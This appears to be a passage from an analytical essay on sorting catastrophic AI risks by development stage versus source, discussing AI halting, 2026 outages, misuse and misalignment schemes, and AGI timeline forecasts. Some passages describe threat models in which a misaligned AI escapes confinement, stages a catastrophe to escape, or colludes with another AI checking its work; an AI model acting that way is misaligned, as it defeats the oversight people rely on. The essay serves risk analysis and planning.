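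Neither theorem makes halting likely. Nobody can prove that a typical web server will never crash, but its owner can use ten years of records to make a good estimate of how often it will. The same kind of evidence could exist for an AI. *A Map* had made the more modest claim that the AI halting problem is about as complex as Turing's. The stronger claim of 2018 adds little to the case for worrying about halting, and the risk from bugs and hardware does not depend on Turing's theorem.

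### Dependence and intelligence

According to the paper, an AI singleton's halt becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more advanced, but this is true only if people also rely on it more. If a brilliant AI that only proves theorems stops, mathematicians will have to wait or do the work themselves. Suppose instead that a far less capable program balances the electricity supply for 50 million people, in a country where nobody remembers how to do it by hand. If that program stops, people may die within days.

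The harm from a halt depends on what the system runs, how long it is down and how long people can manage without it, none of which is a measure of the system's intelligence. A hospital with three days of generator fuel will get through a one-day power cut, but in a ten-day cut it will have to find more fuel or move its patients.

Turchin and Denkenberger had already described such a disaster at the bottom of their scale, where a narrow AI virus shuts down essential computers, which they expected to leave people without food, heating and medication. They also listed nuclear plants, stores of spent nuclear fuel and dams among the facilities that become dangerous without constant maintenance. At the top of the scale an AI halts by itself, but losing heating would harm people just as much in either case.

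Intelligence does have indirect effects on how dangerous a system is to lose, and these might raise or lower the danger. People will hand more work to a capable system than to a poor one, and may lose the skills to take it back. They may also be unable to repair a system they don't understand. But unlike a thermostat, a superintelligence that cared about people could foresee its own failure and prepare for it with backup systems, stores of food and instructions that people could follow.

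The best defence of the paper's arrangement is that dependence would be most complete under a singleton, with no second system to take over and perhaps no engineers. A singleton's halt is therefore the worst case of a problem that can arise at any level. A civilisation could become just as dependent on software far below human ability, and would then face much the same danger.

### What recent outages show about dependence

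Ordinary computer failures provide some evidence. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks. The list includes failures of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, two of the leading AI systems, but the two most disruptive failures of November began in much simpler technology.

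The first was in Microsoft 365, a package of email and other office software. According to Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), more than 430 million people use its apps, and reports of trouble came from 74 countries and territories within an hour. A judge in Manchester stopped a trial and sent the jury home. British police could not receive crime reports online, and pharmacies warned of delays to prescriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble connecting to Microsoft's tools, so the failure also affected some of the world's most capable AI systems. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

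The cause resembled the "sleeping" bug in the 2018 paper. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had updated its gateway servers in July. The update passed its tests and ran for more than three months without trouble. But the tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on machines with more cores. In November, extra traffic arrived from Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting service, while an unrelated fault had put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. Servers began to fail, and their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

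Such a failure speeds up because each server that fails leaves more work for the rest. If total traffic stays the same and the servers share it equally, losing 14% of them gives each remaining server about 16% more work, and losing 80% gives each one five times its normal load. Spare servers are a good defence against independent faults, but here they all had the same bug. A self-improving AI that tested its next version on a small scale could miss a bug for the same reason Microsoft did.

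Recovery was slow because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that came back online, and the automated recovery system was not designed for so broad a failure. Microsoft also could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so its engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the old behaviour. They could do this because they understood the code and still had electricity, working telephones and food.

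A day after the Microsoft outage began, a communications failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the failure to one newly installed router, a device that directs data through a network, at a remote site. The router had overwhelmed the agency's whole network, as Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, and airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights. Although a router is among the least intelligent machines, few AI systems could have grounded so many aircraft by stopping.

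The table compares these two failures with two others that Haranas describes.

| Outage in 2026 | What went wrong | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November | A dormant bug spread overload from server to server | About 24 hours | 74 countries and territories |
| US air traffic network, November | A new router overwhelmed the network | About 5 hours for the ground stop | Nearly 20,000 cancelled flights |
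| Google Cloud in London, October | An underground cable failed, and faulty control logic delayed the return of power | About 6 hours | Banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses |
| Cloudflare, February | A cleanup program read an empty value as an order to remove everything | 6 hours | About 1,100 blocks of internet addresses |

Backups can cause failures as well as prevent them. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes six unrelated failures between 12 and 17 November, including the two above. Another was at Workday, a business software company, where an unintended connection between the disaster recovery system and the live databases disrupted more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala found little in common between the technical causes, but in each case an organisation had lost something it depended on, and its work stopped.

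### How far this is from a global catastrophe

These outages were expensive and inconvenient, but they came nowhere near ending civilisation. In almost every case people had another way of doing the job, even if it was worse. The police asked people to telephone, and pharmacies were slower than usual. Haranas reports that after drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March, customers moved their work to data centres elsewhere.

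To cause a global catastrophe, a failure would have to affect food, water or power over most of the world and last longer than people's reserves. A 24-hour outage would use up about 1% of reserves that last three months. People would also have to be unable to repair the failure for all that time, or the damage would have to continue after the computers came back. The outages of 2026 show that a single fault can spread across the world in hours, but people were able to fix all of them.

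Short outages in a world with many independent systems are weak evidence about how long an outage would last in a world that has handed much more over to one system. Microsoft's engineers could repair its servers because the rest of society was still working. If a single fault stopped power, transport and communications together, repair crews might be unable to reach the equipment or even learn what was wrong.

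Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that a large enough failure of infrastructure might lead to famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. They cited a chapter by Robin Hanson on social collapse and a 2016 conference paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, which Denkenberger wrote with Cole and others. They were right to focus on food, because modern farming needs fuel, fertiliser and machinery, and cities need transport to bring the harvest in. But soil, sunlight and rain would remain after a loss of industry. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when farmers had no tractors or factory-made fertiliser, and more than eight billion are alive now. If farmers had to return to those methods without preparation, the famine could kill billions of people and might well end civilisation, but many farming communities would probably survive. Extinction would need a further cause,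 such as drones that kept killing people, or people being unable to live without their implants.

How bad the famine became would depend largely on preparation. Stored food would give people time to plant more land, but they would also need seeds, hand tools and somebody who knew how to use them. Governments could estimate a country's dependence on any automated system by asking how long each essential service could continue without it and how long people would need to restore the service. A service that could last two days without the system but would take two weeks to restore is already in danger, whatever level of AI runs it.

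## Sorting AI risks by stage compared with sorting by source or intent

Most current classifications of AI risk leave out the system's development stage. A source-based scheme sorts risks by where the harm originates, such as an attacker, a faulty system or a race between companies. An intent-based scheme sorts them by whether anyone intended the harm. In practice the two overlap, because people looking for the source of a harm usually want to know whether someone acted on purpose.

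### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often with malicious aims, and accidents, where the AI behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed a further perspective, structural risk. A technology can change the situation in which people make decisions, so that harm follows even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended.

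Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a very large war. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to find, a state that feared losing them might strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

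One can identify structural risks by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have made much difference. Stopping a malicious user prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer prevents an accident. If the risk would be about the same whoever made the decisions, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to incentives and institutions. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

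The source assigned to an accident can depend on how far back one traces its causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Turchin and Denkenberger used the safety driver, who was not watching the road, as their example of human error, and also concluded that the car needed to recognise pedestrians better. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, so on this evidence better recognition would have helped little. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The same death can therefore be classified as human error, a technical fault or the result of competition.

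*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risks as overlapping with accidents and misuse. One could limit the category to risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague.

Dafoe later contributed to Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which uses a more detailed version of the same division. It describes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI to do harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does such harm. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realising that it will. Structural risks arise between several people, organisations or AIs, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

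This classification separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because each needs different remedies. A developer can keep dangerous abilities away from malicious users by restricting access and monitoring use. It needs better training and oversight to address misalignment, along with security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single company cannot create.

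Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned AI might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. Their definitions also seem to leave out a hacker who builds an AI to kill everyone. This isn't misuse or misalignment as they define them, because the AI does what its developer intended, and it isn't a mistake or a structural problem either. The gap matters little to a company planning how to protect its own models, but it would be serious in a list of all the ways AI could end civilisation.

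Even this scheme assumes a stage of development. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They had to choose a range of capability before they could decide which risks to consider under each source.

### The agency axis of the 2018 table

Turchin and Denkenberger had already combined the two principles. The rows of their main table are stages, and the columns record whose agency causes each catastrophe. They included agency to show whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

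They began with a distinction by Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, between "errors" and "terrors". Terrors are the work of people who want to kill everyone. They added people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as AI company owners who put profit before safety. They put "rationally" in quotation marks because these people ignore what happens when many others take the same gamble. If 20 companies each accept an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 33%.

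The paper classifies AIs that have goals of their own by their relationship with people. A non-aligned AI, such as the paperclip maximizer, has goals unrelated to human values. A wrongly aligned AI, such as the smile maximizer, is supposed to serve human values but misinterprets them. An AI might also faithfully serve malevolent people. A separate column covers an AI's own errors and bugs.

"Interaction of agents" covers arms races and other situations where each party acts sensibly but the result is bad for all of them. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that regulating any one agent could not prevent such outcomes, though measures affecting the whole of society might. The category closely resembles the idea of structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe published nine months later.

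The last two columns involve no agency. A tool AI has no goals of its own, and an oracle AI only answers questions, but either might recommend something that looks good and turns out to be disastrous. The absence of AI could also contribute to a catastrophe. For example, if fear of superintelligence delayed AI for decades, people might have no adequate defence against engineered pathogens.

The version below has the same entries as the original table, with its eight rows grouped into the three main levels.

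| Agency | Narrow AI | Young AI | Mature AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure; wrong command to a robotic army | | |
| Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology; swarms of killer drones | | |
| "Rational" risk-taking | Decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI; early adoption of untested AI | | |
| AI errors and bugs | "Self-improving" ransomware | | Halting; late-stage philosophical problems |
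| Non-aligned AI | | AI kills people for world domination; stages a catastrophe to escape; uses human atoms as material | Paperclip maximizer |
| Wrongly aligned AI | | | Smile maximizer |
| AI serving malevolent people | | Doomsday weapon for global blackmail | Evil AI |
| Interaction of agents | Unemployment; an economy that no longer needs people | Robots replace humans | Cold war between two AIs; attack by an alien AI |
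| Tool or oracle AI | Help with other weapons of mass destruction; super-addictive drug | | |
| AI's absence | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled | Non-sentient simulations replace humans | "Ignorant AI", which ignores humanity |

### Whether the pattern comes from the labels

The table lists human error, terror and "rational" risk-taking only under narrow AI, so people seem to stop being a source of risk after that stage. Non-aligned AI first appears at the young level, while interaction between agents appears at every level. A reader might conclude that society should worry about people first and about AI later.

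As AI becomes more capable, the table moves human malice to another row. The "evil AI" at the mature level is made by someone like the hacker who wants to kill or torture everyone. This fits the paper's own description of human terror, which includes hackers who produce AI weapons, but the table lists it as an AI serving malevolent people. Merging the two rows would put malice at all three levels.

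The same is true of error. The smile maximizer destroys humanity because its designers chose a bad measure of happiness, and the paper says that faults in programming an AI's goals may count as human error. Combining human error with wrong alignment would give entries at both the narrow and the mature level. The row for "rational" risk-taking is empty at the young level but should have an entry there, since the paper describes teams launching self-improving AIs before they are ready because a rival is about to do so.

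Interaction between agents appears at every level partly because it keeps the same label whether the agents are companies, states or superintelligences, whereas the label for human wrongdoing changes once the AI becomes an agent.

The agency axis was meant to show where to aim prevention, and the person to stop is the attacker, whether they use a narrow AI or build an evil superintelligence. There is still a reason to label the two cases differently, because someone who attacks with a narrow AI usually has to keep directing it, whereas the builder of an evil superintelligence may have no further role once it is running.

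Misalignment more plausibly starts later, since an AI can't pursue the wrong goals until it has goals. But Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that a self-driving car already has a main goal and subgoals. They also described ransomware that pays people to improve it as a "Bitcoin maximizer", which makes it sound much like a small paperclip maximizer, but they listed it under bugs. Whether misalignment starts late therefore depends on how much agency an AI needs before its faults count as bad goals.

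Reading the empty cells for human agency as a sign of low risk would be especially misleading. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI with general intelligence would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, though alignment need not do so in principle. If they are right, human malice could become more dangerous at later stages, partly because of success in preventing misalignment.

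### Whether the table reveals new risks

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that their table helps identify several new risks that people typically overlook. In their summary of the paper, they more cautiously describe some scenarios as "new or underexplored" and give three examples: bioterrorists using narrow AI, threats from young AI, and the halting of a late-stage AI.

None of these risks seems to have been discovered by making the table. Turchin's 2015 post, *A Map*, already included failures during takeoff and the halting of an advanced AI. For the biological scenario, the paper cites a 2017 article that Turchin wrote with Denkenberger and another colleague about several pandemics happening at once. Placing these risks among the others in the table may have helped readers notice them.

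Gaps in a table can reveal something new. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements by weight and properties, he left spaces for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties. Chemists later found several of them. His gaps were informative because the properties of the elements followed a regular pattern. In the 2018 table, 54 of the 80 cells are empty. There are entries in 12 of 20 cells at the narrow level, 8 of 20 at the mature level, and only 6 of 40 at the young level, which the paper describes as the most dangerous.

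The paper does not explain these gaps. Some cells may be impossible to fill. For example, a tool AI with no goals of its own can't rebel against its creators, so it doesn't belong in the row for the treacherous turn. Other cells may be empty because nobody had thought of a suitable risk, or only because the paper left out an example, since the caption describes the entries as "iconic examples". Without knowing which reason applies, readers can't predict anything from a gap alone.

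The paper's text could have filled several gaps in the table. The paper discusses an AI that halts while rewriting its code, but the table lists no bug at the young level. The section on young AI also includes Lem's toothpaste story, but the table lists no oracle AI at that level.

Elsewhere, the text and the table disagree:

- The table puts a cold war between two AIs in the singleton row, while the text discusses such conflicts as part of a slow takeoff, before any singleton exists.
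- It lists blackmail with a doomsday weapon under AI serving malevolent people, but in the text the AI makes the threat for its own purposes and might even be benevolent.
- It has a hidden AI using human atoms as material, while the text discusses this as something an AI might do after taking over the world.
- It lists the replacement of people by non-sentient simulations under AI's absence, although the text describes this as something that could go wrong with uploaded minds or a benevolent AI.

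Moving the human atoms entry to the mature level would leave the pattern unchanged, because other non-aligned AIs would remain at the young level. Moving the blackmail entry would matter more, because no entry at the young level would then involve a malevolent person, even though, according to the paper, a military might create an AI during a slow takeoff. The table is therefore least reliable about human agency at the young level, where it has the most gaps.

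The grid can still help people search for risks if they work through its gaps. Under human terror and hidden AI, for example, a doomsday cult might give an escaped AI the electricity and repairs it needs. Under jailed AI and interaction between agents, two companies might use their AIs to check each other's work, and the AIs might help each other escape. Other people may well have thought of both scenarios already. The paper mainly used the grid to arrange risks that its authors had already collected.

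### What each kind of total hides

An example with invented numbers shows what each way of sorting leaves out. Suppose there are only two sources of catastrophe, misuse and misalignment, and two stages, narrow and young. Suppose also that at most one catastrophe can happen, so the probabilities add. In each of three imaginary worlds, the total risk is 20%.

| World | Misuse: narrow, young | Misalignment: narrow, young | Totals by source: misuse, misalignment | Totals by stage: narrow, young |
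|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9%, 1% | 1%, 9% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| B | 2%, 8% | 1%, 9% | 10%, 10% | 3%, 17% |
| C | 9%, 9% | 1%, 1% | 18%, 2% | 10%, 10% |

Sorting only by source does not distinguish World A from World B, since each has a 10% risk from misuse and a 10% risk from misalignment. But half of the risk in World A comes from narrow AI, while 85% of the risk in World B comes at the young stage. A defence that halved every risk at the young stage, but was not ready any earlier, would reduce the total risk by 5 percentage points in World A and by 8.5 in World B.

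Existing source-based schemes can hide the same kind of difference. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society. Malfunctions include both fabricated information, which AI was already producing, and loss of control, which they judged AI systems at the time incapable of causing. The report's text makes this difference clear, but a single figure for all malfunctions would hide it.

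Sorting only by stage has the opposite weakness. Worlds A and C both have a 10% risk at each stage, but misuse accounts for half of the total risk in World A and nine-tenths in World C. Suppose a new alignment method eliminated misalignment but, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, made AI more useful to malicious people, so that misuse at the young stage became 50% more likely. The total risk would fall from 20% to 10.5% in World A but rise to 22.5% in World C. A government that knew only the totals by stage could not tell whether the method would nearly halve the risk or increase it.

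Each scheme therefore omits information that the other includes, and even both sets of totals may not be enough. In a hypothetical World D, misuse has a 1% chance at the narrow stage and 9% at the young stage, while misalignment has 9% and then 1%. The totals by source and by stage are all 10%, as in World A, but the main danger at each stage is reversed. Only the probabilities for each combination of source and stage distinguish the two worlds. This is the best argument for crossing the two principles as the 2018 table does, although that table's cells contain examples rather than the probabilities this comparison needs.

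### Seven dimensions without a stage

Later work has taken up the idea of using several dimensions but has not always kept stage among them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites the 2018 scheme as an earlier attempt to organise catastrophic risks along two dimensions, AI level and agency, beside Yampolskiy's matrix of timing and cause. Chin then describes risks along seven others:

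- intent: whether someone means the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful
- entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both
- polarity: whether one agent is responsible or several interact
- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascading failures
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to third parties
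- order: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect

This classification keeps much of the 2018 agency axis but divides it among intent, entity and polarity. This avoids the problem with the evil AI, because one can record both that a person intended the harm and that an AI carried it out, rather than choosing a single column. It also separates the number of agents from the presence of feedback between them, which "interaction of agents" tends to combine.

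Chin applies the dimensions to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each dimension has suitable precautions, such as checking customers' identities to guard against intentional harm and investigating past failures to guard against unintentional harm. Some of the classifications are debatable, and Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. For example, Chin classifies the weapons as having "internalized" reach, meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, but a pandemic would kill people with no connection to the attacker or the AI.

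The seven dimensions include neither the AI's level of capability nor the stage at which a risk appears. Chin notes that nanoweapons and biological weapons have similar dimensions. Someone could try to make a biological weapon with today's technology, whereas the self-replicating machines that Turchin and Denkenberger feared do not exist. A government that relied on the seven dimensions alone would have no reason to prepare for biological weapons before nanoweapons.

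Chin returns to capability elsewhere in the paper, when tracing the steps from hazard to harm. The path to a biological attack begins with an AI tool for biological design, and the path to sudden loss of control with a superintelligent AI. These starting points would put the two risks at opposite ends of the 2018 scale. If the capability that each path requires were added as an eighth dimension, planners could compare risks by stage while keeping the more detailed account of their sources.

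## What the order of stages implies about when risks arrive

A government that sorts AI risks by source knows whom to watch, but not how soon each risk could arrive. Turchin and Denkenberger thought their stages could help with timing, because the link between an AI's power and time "provides an estimate of the time to prepare the defense". They stated the argument only in that one sentence, but it needs four steps. First, different kinds of catastrophe become possible in a fixed order as AI becomes more capable. Second, AI becomes more capable over time. Third, the catastrophes therefore become possible at a series of dates. Fourth, the time before each date is the time people have to prepare for that stage.

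### From an order to a timetable

The first step is only partly true. Escape has to come before world takeover, but AI systems need not gain every capability in a fixed order. For example, disastrous hacking could come before or after self-improvement.

The second step is fairly safe over decades if it refers to the best AI in existence, since people rarely forget how to build something so valuable. Progress could still stop, and Turchin and Denkenberger themselves described a future in which technical difficulties or a permanent ban hold AI at about the human level. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments can deliberately lengthen a stage, its end date depends partly on policy.

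The third step needs information that the first two don't supply. Young AI might follow narrow AI after five years or after fifty, and the order of the stages would be the same. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore relied mainly on a survey for their dates.

### The dates of 2018 and the forecasts of 2026

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. On average, they gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore dated human-level AI to 2061. They also wrote that "robotic brains" could appear as early as 2024, and their table lists 2100 for singleton AI.

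The first of these dates is an early possibility, the second is an even chance, and the third has no probability attached. Because they are different kinds of date, subtracting 2024 from 2061 does not show that people have 37 years between the two stages.

The 2100 date for the singleton is the hardest to defend. Grace and colleagues did not ask about singletons, and Turchin and Denkenberger gave no other source for the date. The date also conflicts with their own text, in which the stages between seed AI and world takeover may take weeks or years. If human-level AI arrived in 2061 and takeoff lasted even five years, the singleton would arrive in the 2060s.

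They also misreported the survey's early forecasts, writing that around 10% of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. Grace and colleagues actually found that the average forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years, or by 2025. A planner might find that harder to dismiss than a confident prediction from one researcher in ten.

Even the figure of 2061 depends on how the survey worded the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people, though they considered the two questions logically similar. On average, these respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years, or by 2138. If Turchin and Denkenberger had used that answer, their table would have placed human-level AI 38 years after the singleton.

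*Forecasting AI Progress* found that the results of a 2019 survey did not differ significantly from those of 2016, although people who answered both surveys moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076. By 2026 most forecasts gave earlier dates than the original one, though the dates varied widely depending on who answered and what they were forecasting.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected 59 answers in February 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Commenters objected that the sample is biased towards early dates, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and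 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* surveyed another group whose work involves threats, and got similar answers. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

A broader panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. Its definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, and AGI would count as having arrived once most of the panel agreed that it existed. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

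The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (80% of 50%). The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives at all, so a rough interpolation puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. That is surprisingly close to 2061, given that the new definition is easier to meet.

This panel may have underestimated how fast AI will progress. Its median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured one model at 3.1 hours. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

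The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the AI Futures Project had a simple way to calculate such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers about twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, putting the date in spring 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would put it in late 2027. These forecasts assume that only technical limits slow progress, so they would not apply if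 the group's own proposal for a delay succeeded.

| Forecast | Date of survey or forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, by task | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, by occupation | 2016 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2138 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeat respondents | 2019 | High-level machine intelligence | 2076 |
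| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of roles | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Much of the spread comes from the forecasts predicting different events. An automated coder would be close to the line between narrow and young AI, while an AI that does every task better than people might be well past it. A company could have the first for years before anyone had the second. Someone who wants to know when the young AI stage begins therefore has to decide which event marks its start before choosing a forecast.

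### When the order is wrong

A timetable can put every event too early or too late, or put events in the wrong order. The forecasts in the 2016 survey probably did both. Grace and colleagues reported median forecasts by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. Depending on the region, the median was 10 to 20 years for automating retail sales, 31 to 46 years for surgery, and 80 to 124 years (2096 to 2140) for AI research. The researchers thus expected their own job to be automated decades after surgery.

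In 2026 AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies and is far from replacing surgeons. This doesn't yet refute the survey's forecast, because the survey asked about full automation and people still direct the research. But forecasters who expect an automated coder by 2028 evidently don't expect AI research to be among the last jobs automated.

The order of the stages affects how much of the economy is automated when AI begins to improve itself. If AI became able to do AI research last, robots and automated factories would already be everywhere, and an AI that rebelled could use them. If it becomes able to do that research early, people will still be driving the lorries and repairing the power lines, and an AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity.

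Some of the risks in the 2018 table could also arrive in reverse order. Turchin and Denkenberger put attacks by narrow AI in the first of their three levels, but the version they thought might cause extinction involved malware in billions of highly autonomous robots. If AI learns to do research before anyone builds those robots, this narrow AI catastrophe will become possible only after self-improvement has begun.

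Mistakes about the order of risks also need a different correction from mistakes about their timing. Suppose a government expects cyberattacks to become catastrophic in 5 years and engineered pandemics in 15, so it spends its whole budget on computer security. More money for the same plan might help it catch up if both dangers arrive sooner, but won't help if the pandemic comes first, because the government would need to have already started on pandemic defenses. It is therefore reasonable to do some early work on every serious danger, even if this delays work on the one that seems closest.

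### Catastrophe may become easier to cause

The argument from stages also treats the ability needed for each catastrophe as fixed, but Turchin argued in 2021 that it is falling. How hard it is for a person or an AI to find the simplest way to kill everyone, which he called the "computational complexity" of "omnicide", depends on the available tools. Better machines for reading and synthesising DNA, for example, make it easier to create a dangerous virus, so a less capable AI could help someone do it. Turchin thought that a narrow AI, or one just above human level, might be able to kill everyone by fairly simple means. Earlier writers had often assumed that only a superintelligence could do so, perhaps by inventing molecular machines.

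A catastrophe therefore becomes possible when rising AI ability meets the falling level of ability required to cause it. Suppose AI ability is 40 on some scale and rises by 5 points a year, and a catastrophe requires 100. If the requirement stays at 100, AI will reach it in 12 years. If the requirement falls by 3 points a year, AI will reach it in seven and a half years, at 77.5.

Falling difficulty can also change the order in which catastrophes become possible. A second catastrophe with a fixed requirement of 80 would become possible after eight years. It looks nearer at the start, but the first becomes possible six months before it. A scheme that ranks catastrophes by the ability they require would put these two in the wrong order unless someone kept updating the requirements.

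In the extreme case, the requirement falls so low that people can cause the catastrophe without any AI. Turchin gave accidental nuclear war with existing weapons as an example. Growing dependence on computers also lowers the requirement, because an attacker needs less skill to cause a collapse in a society that can't produce food without computers.

Turchin wrote only about causing a catastrophe becoming easier, but people can also make it harder by repairing software, checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and keeping machinery that works without a network. If defences raised the requirement in the example by 5 points a year, AI would never reach it. Turchin also distinguished the date when a catastrophe becomes technically possible from the date when it happens. The first date could pass without a catastrophe if nobody with the necessary tools wanted to use them.

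### How much time this leaves

Even a correct timetable would show only when each danger starts. Weaker systems stay in use when stronger ones appear, so the dangers from narrow AI continue into later stages and may grow as vulnerable hardware spreads. Defenders must therefore keep each stage's protections in place when the next begins. If each stage needs 10 teams, the world needs 10 in the first stage, 20 in the second and 30 in the third.

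The best reply is that later defenders will have better AI to help them. This is probably true of a large technology company, but less true of a hospital running 15-year-old equipment, which may remain vulnerable to an old attack no matter how capable the best AI is.

A fast takeoff might leave almost no time between stages. If a defence against an escaped AI takes three years to build and takeoff lasts six months, people have to start building it before the first sign of rebellion. They could still use the order of the treacherous turn, jailed AI and hidden AI to decide what to prepare, but everything needed for the young AI stage would have to be ready before that stage began.

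Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. The AI Futures Project thinks faster takeoffs are more plausible than that, but in August 2026 it lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast ones, because it had realised that developers must spend time training a new model before they can benefit from improved software. However, one of its forecasters thought that once AI could also automate hardware research, the step from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would be quite unlikely to take five years or more. Governments often take more than five years to design and build a large public system.

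### Planning for the earliest plausible date

Forecasters usually report the median date for the arrival of dangerous AI. Turchin thought this the wrong date for planning, because people who prepared by then would be unready in half of all cases. Engineers who want to keep a bridge safe need to know the earliest time it might collapse, not the average time. He proposed being ready by the date when the chance of arrival reached a low threshold, which he put at 5% in the body of his paper and 10% in its summary.

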